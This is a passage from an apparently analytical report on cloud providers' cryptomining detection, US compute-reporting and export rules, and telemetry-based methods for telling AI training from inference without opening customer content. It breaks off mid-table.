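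The scan produces an alert, called a finding, in the customer's security console. Sample findings in Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* contain the matched rule or the name of the mining program, the share of memory pages that matched, and the machine and project. They also give the program's name, its location on disk and its arguments, the text someone typed to start it. The arguments are useful evidence when the program is a miner, but if the scanner flagged a training job by mistake, they could include the location of a dataset or the settings of an unreleased model.

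Google Cloud's scanner processes more data than it includes in a finding. Google Cloud states that its automated analysis system takes the contents of memory as input and encrypts the data in transit. The scanning takes place in the machine's own region, but Google may store findings elsewhere. It also keeps basic diagnostic and statistical information about the projects it protects. After an alert, the customer's staff investigate further. Google advises them to contact the machine's owner, examine the running programs and search stored files for words that cryptocurrency miners use.

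The scanner cannot read machines that use confidential computing. A separate check for malware on disks does not work when customers manage their own encryption keys.

Google also notifies customers, on a "best-effort" basis, of mining that Google itself has identified (Dininger and Sundararajan, 2025, *Introducing Google Cloud Abuse Event Logging to enable automated incident remediation*). It can respond with a warning or suspend the affected machine or the whole project. Google Cloud's published log format has fields for the machine, its network addresses and the times when mining started and ended. It has no field for the detection method, so customers may not learn from the notice what Google examined.

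### Finding miners from network records

A miner usually has to contact a mining pool, a service that distributes work and shares out the coins. Providers can look for this contact without reading memory. Google's Event Threat Detection compares network logs with lists of addresses and domain names linked to mining. Google Cloud's *Malware* describes an alert that gives the addresses at both ends of the connection, the ports and the protocol, but not the contents of the traffic. Customers must also turn on logging of domain name lookups to catch suspicious ones, according to Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*.

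AWS's GuardDuty service uses similar network records and the log of commands that users send to their cloud accounts. Customers who want AWS to watch programs inside their machines can add Runtime Monitoring, which uses small programs installed there. This is consistent with AWS's claim that its staff cannot read a virtual machine's memory from outside.

A cryptomining campaign that began on November 2, 2025 shows how much account records can reveal. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*, the attackers used stolen passwords or keys and had miners running within 10 minutes of gaining access. They first tested how many machines they could start, then created 14 groups that could each grow to 999 machines. GuardDuty flagged connections to known mining domains, logins from unusual places and commands that were unusual for the accounts. AWS's engineers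 recognised a single campaign when they saw the same techniques in several customers' accounts, a comparison no individual customer could have made.

Network detection makes different mistakes from memory scanning. A miner can hide its destination by connecting through an intermediary that is not on any list, and AWS notes that alerts based on its traffic logs do not cover IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing. Legitimate blockchain companies contact the same domains as thieves, so AWS's *Why did I receive a GuardDuty CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B!DNS finding type* tells them to suppress the alerts. The logs also don't show whether mining is allowed, since AWS permits it with written approval.

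### Reading, scanning and inferring

| | A person reads content | A program scans for a known pattern | Someone infers from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An engineer opens a training script | VM Threat Detection searches memory for miners | Microsoft studies storage bills |
| Access needed | Readable files or memory | Readable files or memory | Bills, meters, network logs or business documents |
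| What people learn | Potentially anything in the material | Whether the pattern is present, and details of the match | Amounts, times, places and contacts |
| Main source of error | Misunderstanding the material | Altered or unlisted software | Several activities that leave similar records |

A person who opens a file to answer one question may learn other things and cannot forget them. A scanner reports only what its rules specify. Inference does not require opening the content, but the person doing it may choose the wrong explanation. Network-based mining detection counts as inference, even though a program does the matching, because it uses connection records rather than the customer's files or memory.

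Customers and providers can reasonably disagree about whether scanning counts as inspection. A provider can argue that it does not, since no employee sees the memory and a machine without a match produces no finding. A hash comparison is especially narrow because it can show that a page matches one on the list, but not what the other pages contain. Google Cloud also promises to analyse "only what is necessary to detect threats". The customer receives the results and can turn the service off, so the scan is more like antivirus software than surveillance.

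One reason to call this scanning inspection is that it requires access to customer data, which the contracts generally restrict for programs as well as for people. Google Cloud writes that its service "accesses" memory and copies of disks. A provider can also change what a scanner looks for by changing its list. If someone added hashes from a published model's weights, the scanner could in principle report which customers were running that model, provided the weights passed through memory in their published form. A match can also have serious consequences, including an investigation by people or the suspension of a project.

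The argument from access is stronger because the software can still read the data, whatever the provider promises it will report. Scanning should therefore count as inspection, though a much more limited kind than reading by a person. How limited it is depends on who writes the rules, what a finding contains and who receives it. Google's mining scan is relatively easy to accept because customers want to catch the thief and can refuse the service. Neither would be true of a compulsory scan that reported to a regulator.

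Large training runs would also be harder to identify than mining programs, because mining programs contain distinctive code, while a small experiment and a very large training run may use the same AI software. A scanner that recognised the software could report that a machine was probably training a model, but not how large the whole job was. To work that out from memory, it would have to extract details such as the model's size and the number of machines working together, which the developer may regard as trade secrets.

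## What compute rules would require a provider to know

US rules have mostly called for less information from providers than a memory scan would reveal. Since 2023, the federal government has issued or proposed several rules about who uses large amounts of computing power. A provider's sales and equipment records contain most of the facts these rules call for. But a few rules depend on what a model is for or which data it was trained on, and those records aren't enough to determine either.

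### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), placed most of its reporting duties on AI developers. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans for training powerful models, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers already knew these facts about their own models, so the reporting did not require anyone to inspect a rented machine.

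For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10<sup>23</sup> operations. An accelerator performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need about 28,000 hours to reach it, which would cost around $83,000 at $3 an hour. Many customers spend that much on unrelated work. A provider told to find biological models could use its bills to list candidates, but it would then have to ask each customer about its data or inspect the data. The order avoided this problem by giving the duty to developers.

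Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order's interim definition covered machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equal to 100,000 of the accelerators in the example. A provider could establish all of this from its purchase records and network plan. Because the definition used the theoretical maximum, the provider didn't need to know how busy the machines were or what they were running.

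The order's main requirement for compute providers concerned foreign customers. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster of that size. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

A provider can use bills alone to rule out a reportable run by many customers. At full speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take nearly 28 million accelerator-hours, or about $83 million at $3 an hour. The customer in the earlier billing example bought 2.4 million hours, less than a tenth of what it would need. If a customer bought 50 million hours, the provider could tell from the bill only that a reportable run was possible. The customer might have trained one large model or several smaller ones, or spent the time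 on inference. To know which, the provider would need the customer's own statement or telemetry from which it could classify the workload. Providers relying on bills can also miss a run if a developer splits it between two of them so that neither sells enough hours to reach the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so none of these duties applies in December 2026.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

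In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, proposed regulations to carry out the order's instructions on cloud services. The proposed rules covered companies that sell computing resources, including managed services, on which customers can run software they choose, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

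Each provider would have needed a customer identification programme, similar to the checks banks make when someone opens an account. The executive order had called for foreign resellers of US cloud services to keep certain records: names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet addresses and times of access. It also called for resellers to limit other parties' access to this information. These records don't include workload content, but access logs are still sensitive because they can show when and where a customer's engineers work. A narrower programme could establish most customers' identities from account forms, payment records and company registers.

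The proposal's other main duty was to report foreign training runs. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, this duty applies when the provider knows of a transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a covered model. The word "could" makes this condition much easier to establish. A provider might report a foreign customer just for renting enough accelerators for long enough to train such a model, without classifying the workload. This would keep the workload private, but a government list of possible developers of dangerous models would then include companies that only run inference.

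According to a summary on JD Supra, the report had to identify the foreign customer and give information about the training run. The Secretary of Commerce was to publish the technical criteria for covered models later. If the Secretary had kept a threshold based on the number of computing operations, providers could have started with their billing records. If the criteria had instead depended on a model's abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, providers would have needed test results that only the developer was likely to have.

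In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini criticised this definition as broad enough to cover any sufficiently large model. It also objected to the range of companies affected. Commerce had suggested that the rules would cover services for looking up domain names or relaying internet traffic, although customers do not run arbitrary programs on them. The firm warned that this would impose complex obligations on smaller companies.

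BIS had described its text as consistent with the public understanding of such services. The executive order had also told Commerce to avoid unduly burdening resellers, and had allowed exemptions for providers with good security practices. These answers do not fully meet the objection, because a company that only looks up domain names cannot host a training run. Identifying its customers does not help find one, though it may help trace hackers, which was the proposal's other purpose. Heim and colleagues favour a narrower scheme that covers only customers using computing power at the frontier of AI, but they would include domestic customers as well as foreign ones.

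Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, and it appears never to have taken effect. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the reports on training runs. The identity checks also drew on a 2021 order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and confidential computing

The Biden administration published a worldwide system of export controls, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before leaving office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

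ITLawCo, a technology-law consultancy, argued that the rule forced cloud providers to track customers' workloads and that "confidential compute is no longer possible". As evidence, it cited monitoring of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, identity checks, strict security for weights, and twice-yearly reports on customers, workloads and GPU use.

The official summary describes controls on exporting chips and weights, not a general duty for cloud companies to track workloads. Some of the rule's conditions concerned only quantities of hardware. For one exception to the licence requirement, the summary on JD Supra lists a certification by the recipient, a notice to BIS when the recipient reached its yearly limit, and advance notice of large shipments. A shipment counted as large if the total processing performance (TPP) of its chips added up to at least 3.2 million. A chip's TPP is its peak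 speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, so an exporter can calculate a shipment's total from the packing list. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and a shipment of about 200 would have required notice.

The rule also revised a special authorisation for data centers, which let approved operators receive chips without applying for a licence each time. Operators had to apply for this status, so its conditions did not bind every cloud company. ITLawCo's account does not clearly distinguish these conditions from duties on the whole industry.

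Its conclusion would not follow even if every provider had to file the reports it describes. A provider that cannot read a customer's memory can still report who rents the machine, how many accelerators they use and for how long. A requirement to describe workloads in detail would be harder to meet under confidential computing, but the customer could supply the descriptions.

The control on weights better supports ITLawCo's case. A provider that moves a customer's files abroad cannot tell from their size whether they contain the weights of a controlled model. It could ask the customer, but it might need to examine the files or the model's training history to check the answer. That would intrude on content, though only for particular files rather than every workload.

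BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission also removed the classification that had brought model weights under export control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### From the purpose of training to the customer's headquarters

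For most of this period, renting out a chip did not count as exporting it, so a data center could generally rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally buy them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

In May 2025, alongside its announcement on the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on using chips to train AI models. It warned that companies might need a licence if they knew that a model trained for a customer based in China or another country under a US arms embargo would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The need for a licence therefore depended on the model's purpose. The least intrusive evidence of that purpose would be a signed statement of the intended use, together with public information about the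 customer, since bills and power readings cannot distinguish a military model from a civilian one of the same size.

The guidance did not tell providers to search workloads. But in US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider can rely on a customer's statement until it sees signs that the statement is false. For example, it cannot safely ignore a support request that describes a military project.

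The latest rule instead depends mainly on who owns the customer and how much computing power it receives. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the sender knows that the center will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data center begins supplying such a company after the chips arrive, the center's owner or operator may need a licence.

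According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That many H100s would need more than two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, running at full speed on 8-bit numbers. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the 2023 order did, but it requires simpler information about them. Company registers and ownership documents can show where a customer's parent is based, and the rental contract and equipment list give the number and type of accelerators.

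Other parts of the rule require more information:

- Data centers count together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator needs a map of its network as well as a list of each site's chips.
- Indirect supply counts too, so a provider that sells through a reseller must find out who the reseller's customers are. Resellers may regard that list as a trade secret, especially if the provider competes with them.

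BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what the customer uses the accelerators for. A Chinese retailer might use 2,000 of them to recommend products and later switch some to training a language model, with no change in its headquarters or its bill. The provider could ask for a written statement of use and forbid other uses in the contract. To check the statement independently, it would need to classify the workload or look at the code. The exemption was meant to ease the rule, but it gives providers their strongest reason under the rule to inspect what customers are doing. Because the customer benefits from the exemption, it may consent to a check in order to keep it.

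BIS (2026) justified the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on chip shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the size threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as key issues for companies to raise in comments, which are open until January 19, 2027. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered companies from those that serve everyone else. Separation would also help confidentiality, because the provider could count the accelerators in one area without tracing jobs across a shared cluster.

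The rule is in force as of December 2026, though BIS may amend it after considering comments. Data centers that were already supplying affected companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so applicants may have to provide facts that the rule does not mention.

### Bills in Congress

The November rule works through controls on the chips. Congress has considered giving BIS direct authority over remote access, including access to chips that never leave the United States. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS extend export controls to remote use that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security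 Act*.

The bill's effect on confidentiality would depend on the regulations that followed. Providers could rely on business records if BIS defined a serious risk by the customer's nationality and the number of accelerators, but they would need to know the purpose of the work if BIS defined the risk by the model's use.

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt cloud companies' compliance operations, which for nearly 20 years have assumed that providing computing power is not an export. The Senate sponsors argue, in a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), that hostile users can already train models on advanced American chips and that BIS has no authority to require a licence. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.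 On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce. Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report bad actors. The bill covers only what a provider already suspects, so providers would have no duty to gather information. But the legal exceptions in cloud contracts mostly cover disclosures that the law requires. Unless the final text protected providers from claims by their customers, Microsoft in particular could still break its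 contract by volunteering a customer's confidential usage records.

### How a legal duty changes what the contract allows

The contracts make an exception for legal duties, so how much they still protect depends on a rule's wording. If a statute required providers to report every foreign training run they knew about, a provider could comply using the records and statements it already had. A customer could reasonably object if the provider also opened training scripts. AWS, for example, may access content only as necessary to comply with the law, and this statute would not make access necessary.

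If the statute instead required providers to determine which data each large model was trained on, the same clause could permit AWS to open the customer's files, because AWS might have no other reliable way to comply. A regulator can prevent this by specifying the record it wants, such as a list of customers that bought more than 20 million accelerator-hours in a year, and by requiring the developer to supply facts about the model.

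A licence condition would be less clear. If BIS granted a data center a licence on condition that it checked what its Chinese customers were running, the data center could say that the law required the check. The customer could reply that the data center had chosen to apply for the licence and could have stopped the service instead. The data center would be safer if it got the customer's written consent before applying.

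The table shows what information the usual contracts let a provider obtain without such a duty or consent. It doesn't cover passing that information to a regulator, which may need separate permission.

| Duty | Knowledge needed | Least intrusive record | Does the usual contract permit obtaining it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Legal name, location and, under the 2026 rule, ultimate parent company | Account and payment details, company registers | Yes |
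| Report cluster size | Number, type and location of accelerators, and the links between them | The provider's equipment list and network plan | Yes; this is the provider's own information |
| Report a run above a threshold | That training one model took more than the set number of operations | Bills to rule out small customers, then a customer statement or telemetry | Bills, yes; telemetry, usually, though Microsoft limits its use; training scripts, generally no |
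| Identify a model's purpose | What the customer will use the model for | A signed statement of use | The provider may ask; reading code or prompts to check the answer is generally a breach |
| Identify training data | Which datasets the customer used | The customer's own list of datasets | The provider may ask; opening the datasets to check is generally a breach |

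## Measuring and classifying workloads without opening them

Compute rules call for facts about a customer's job, including its size and type. Estimating the size, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, takes little more than a bill and some arithmetic. Workload classification, which here mainly means telling training from other work, is harder, and misclassifying a job can give a provider a reason to open the customer's files.

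### Five levels of information

Heim and colleagues divide what a provider could know about a job into five levels, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers.

| Level | What it contains | Did providers already collect it in 2024? | How a customer could falsify it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | With false documents or account details | Who the customer is |
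| Billing | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible | How much computing the customer could have done |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed | Which nodes work together, and on what kind of job |
| Node telemetry | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some did | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed | How many operations the job took, and what kind of job it was |
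| Code or data | Programs, datasets, training settings | No | By showing the provider something other than what ran | Which model the customer trained, and on which data |

Few customers rent clusters large enough to train a leading model, so Heim and colleagues suggest checking these customers' identities as thoroughly as banks check high-risk clients. Such checks can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

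Billing records are the hardest to falsify, because the provider assigns the machines and counts the hours. But records of this kind contain little information about what a job was for. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that advises researchers on running language models. Its developers collected the scheduling records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster. The records listed each job's utilisation and whether it had finished properly, but not which model it ran. The developers could identify only 903 jobs as likely uses of vLLM, a common program for running language models. They did not search the users' job scripts for more information, because they considered the scripts sensitive.

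Cluster telemetry comes from equipment the provider controls, such as power meters and network switches. Node telemetry comes from the rented machine, so anyone with enough control over that machine's software may be able to alter the readings as well as the job. Heim and colleagues also warn that some of these measurements could expose details of the customer's data.

Code and data can show which datasets a developer used, but contracts generally forbid providers from reading them for this purpose. Even with permission, a provider would have to verify that the script it received was the one that ran.

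### Counting operations

Compute accounting multiplies four numbers:

operations = accelerators × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the largest number of operations it can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak a job achieves. Large training jobs stay well below the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and one another.

Heim and colleagues apply this method to the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 2023 executive order. They estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, but they do not state the peak rate. The standard figure for the H100 is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, with 16-bit numbers. That figure gives a different answer:

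- At 34% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.36 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.
- Ninety days last 7.776 million seconds, in which one H100 performs about 2.61 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.
- Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by 2.61 × 10<sup>21</sup> gives about 38,000 H100s.

An estimate of 60,000 chips requires a peak of about 630 teraFLOP/s or a utilisation of about 22%. The slower PCIe version of the H100 does not explain the gap, since its peak of about 756 teraFLOP/s gives 50,000 chips. The published estimate therefore depends on an unstated assumption or contains a mistake. A provider that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 H100s would miss one that rented 40,000 for 90 days, even though that customer could cross the threshold.

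The peak rate also depends on the number format. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The H100's peak also doubles with 8-bit numbers, which would reduce the required number of chips from 38,000 to about 19,000. A bill does not show which format the customer used, so to rule out a reportable run, a provider has to assume the fastest format and full utilisation. Under those assumptions, 6,500 H100s could reach the threshold in 90 days.

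Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate a theoretical compute budget. If the customer in the earlier billing example ran its 2.4 million accelerator-hours on H100s at 34% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it performed about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 3% of the threshold. Even at full utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it would have reached only 17%.

An empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. The provider can read performance counters, measure how much data moves in and out of an accelerator's memory, or record traffic between nodes. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's tools is unsuitable because it is only the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 100% on this measure while achieving 34% of its peak, and in that case putting the reading into the formula would overestimate the operations almost threefold.

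Power draw is a poor substitute for counters because the energy used per operation varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson and colleagues concluded from measurements on A100s that power readings alone set only a weak limit on how much computing a dishonest operator could have done.

Both kinds of estimate can mislead if the customer ran several jobs on its accelerators or trained part of a model elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that uses 38,000 H100s for a month stays below the threshold, but the rate shows that it could pass the threshold by continuing with another provider.

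They expect splitting to be impractical for the most advanced models because they think each new generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If a regulator sets the threshold just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next model among more than ten providers. This argument is weaker for a model that only slightly exceeds the threshold, since two providers would be enough.

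### Declaration, automated check and follow-up

Compute accounting leaves a small group of customers that rent enough accelerators for a reportable run. To find out what these customers are doing, Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that combines the customer's own statement with telemetry:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a leading model at reasonable cost and speed.
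2. It collects labelled telemetry from known jobs, real or simulated, on each configuration. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
3. It uses this telemetry to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, and tests how well they work.
4. When a customer requests or already uses one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for.
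5. Software checks the declaration against telemetry from the job.
6. The provider follows up where useful, especially when the classifier's confidence is low.

Suppose a customer declares that 20,000 accelerators will answer users' requests for three months. The provider would expect a steady exchange of data with the internet, and activity that rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training in 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators, working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the outside. If the customer's job looked like training, the software would flag it.

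The provider could begin its follow-up by asking the customer about the workload, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank asking a client to explain a suspicious transaction. The customer might reply that it had switched from inference to training several small models, none of which was reportable. The provider could then check whether the nodes had worked as one group or as several. Under one option in the proposal, the provider would tell the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

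Telemetry will not be enough to check some explanations. The provider could then ask for records that reveal less than the code does, such as the number of requests served each day or a list of training jobs with their start and end times. If these didn't resolve the matter, the remaining options would be a proof from protected hardware, where the customer has it, or an inspection of the code. A customer would be better protected if the contract stated this order and named an independent expert for the inspection. Otherwise, the provider's engineers might go straight to the training script, because reading it is the quickest way to close the case.

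### The 95% result from the MIT Supercloud

Heim and colleagues supported their case for classification with research on the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published telemetry from 3,430 jobs they had run and labelled. The jobs used ten families of neural network, including ResNet and U-Net for images, BERT for language, and several networks for data such as molecules. Each node had two Nvidia V100 chips, which were introduced in 2017.

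Tang and colleagues tested several methods for identifying which of 26 network variants was running from about a minute of GPU sensor readings. Seven readings recorded each GPU's utilisation, memory use, temperatures and power draw. One method, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job. It was right only about 83% of the time on the first minute, perhaps because different programs load their data in similar ways.

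In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy above 95% by using recordings of the whole job. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 parts and gave the classifier either the average of each part or a measure of how much the readings in it varied.

Heim and colleagues give three reasons this result may not carry over to commercial clusters. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers. The research covered few hardware configurations and sizes. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

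The experiment also did not test whether classifiers can separate training from inference, which is what regulators need. Tang and colleagues describe the labelled jobs as training jobs, so the classifiers learned only to tell one network from another. The accuracy may be inflated too. The jobs produced 19,481 recordings, with several from each job that ran on several GPUs. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided these recordings at random between the training and test sets, without keeping each job's recordings together. The classifier could then have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on a nearly identical one from the same job.

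### Tests on language models and newer chips

Four studies from 2026 are more relevant to the regulator's problem. Training and inference have different physical effects. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for each piece of text, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to change the weights. In large training jobs, many accelerators also draw power at the same moments. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in cloud data centers, where training left only about 3% headroom in the power supply, compared with 21% for inference.

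In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary GPU counters could reveal training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. The jobs included 152 training runs of models with 7 to 70 billion weights and 264 inference runs of language models. Once a second, they read nine counters covering utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and data transfer.

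A random forest then labelled each 30-second stretch as training or other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised jobs run on GPU models absent from its training data. This is encouraging for providers that add new chips, although the training data could still include the same programs run on other GPUs.

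Rahman and Tajdari point out that their method depends on accurate counter readings. A cloud provider can often secure the counters against its customers, but a company that operates its own machines could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory measurements as signs of GPU use when the machine's own counters cannot be trusted.

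An external sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured its current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights, because the chip then mostly moves data and briefly draws less power.

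Putting a probe on every accelerator would be expensive and would require access to the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore examines what a single meter for a whole facility could detect. In the paper's simulations, power rose and fell about once a second as the accelerators alternated between calculating and exchanging results. A meter taking at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day. Other loads with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector, and the method has not yet been tested on data from a real facility.

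In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) checked declared workloads by recording the current that an H200 drew while idling and during two stages of inference. The software then flagged anything that looked different from this declared work, rather than learning to recognise training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during which the chip was mostly idle and ran inference for less than half an hour. At that rate, 1,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, although one event gives only a rough estimate.

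An alarm in this system means that the work is undeclared, but the work may not be training. Scientific computing would also set off the alarm. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules.

The method requires good recordings of everything the customer is allowed to run. When Kimpson left out recordings of prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, the software flagged all of it. In a small trial, recordings made in a single session led the software to flag 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. A company that often changed its models would have to keep making new recordings, and an inspector would have to supervise them to make sure that no training took place. The inspector might learn a good deal about the company's work.

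Kimpson also tried a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on their own recordings, including some of disguised training. It labelled all the legitimate prompt processing as training. The two experiments used the same type of chip but different models and measuring equipment. A classifier that is accurate on one collection of jobs may therefore fail to recognise another customer's ordinary work.

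The 2026 studies partly answer the doubts about the MIT result, since they cover language models and recent chips and directly test whether training can be told apart from inference. But the researchers still ran or simulated the jobs themselves, and none of the physical tests went beyond eight GPUs in one machine. A reportable run might use tens of thousands of GPUs across many machines.

Public data does not yet fill this gap. The main fine-tuning recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) used four GPUs each, with chips up to the H200. A larger collection from the Shanghai AI Laboratory covers 880,000 jobs from 2023, including language-model training, and could show how well classifiers perform on work that researchers did not stage for a test. Providers have better data, but they would need to label it, which means asking customers what they ran.

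### When most flags are wrong

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose a hypothetical provider runs 10,000 jobs in a year, of which 20 are reportable. Its classifier flags 95% of reportable jobs (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). It would therefore flag 19 reportable jobs and 499 that are not reportable.

The classifier flags 19 of the 20 reportable jobs. It also flags 499 of the other 9,980 jobs, or 5%. Of the 518 flagged jobs, less than 4% are reportable. Most flags are false because ordinary jobs outnumber reportable ones 499 to 1.

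A better classifier can still raise mostly false flags. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the provider would get about 20 correct flags and 305 false ones, so 6% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to leave about 99.8% of ordinary jobs unflagged.

This comparison treats the error rate for a 30-second stretch as if it applied to a whole job. A 90-day job contains 259,200 such stretches, so a 3.06% error rate would produce about 7,900 false flags. If the errors were random, the provider could avoid most of these by acting only when a large share of the stretches looked like training. But if the classifier consistently mistook a customer's prompt processing for training, a longer record would make the provider more confident in the mistake.

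Each false flag puts pressure on the provider to look at the customer's content. The telemetry suggests training, and the bill confirms only that the customer used many accelerators. The customer can say it was running inference, but so could a customer hiding a reportable run. If other records are inconclusive, the training script or the files in memory may be the only evidence that can settle the question. A provider that opened every flagged job would inspect about 26 non-reportable jobs for each reportable one.

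A statute that required providers to resolve every flag would add to this pressure, because the legal exceptions in their contracts might then permit them to read the code. Google could also treat a flag as grounds for using its existing right of review. A rule that let providers close a case based on bills and a signed explanation would expose less, but providers would then accept some false explanations.

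Filtering by cluster size removes most false flags before anyone has to investigate them. A single H100 would need more than 9,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 34% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, so there is no reason to classify a job that runs on one. Small jobs are common. On the cluster described in *OmniPilot*, jobs using a single H100 or A100 made up 81% of demand. The table shows the effect of filtering in the hypothetical example, assuming that all 20 reportable jobs pass the filter and the classifier's error rates stay the same.

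| Jobs the provider classifies | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
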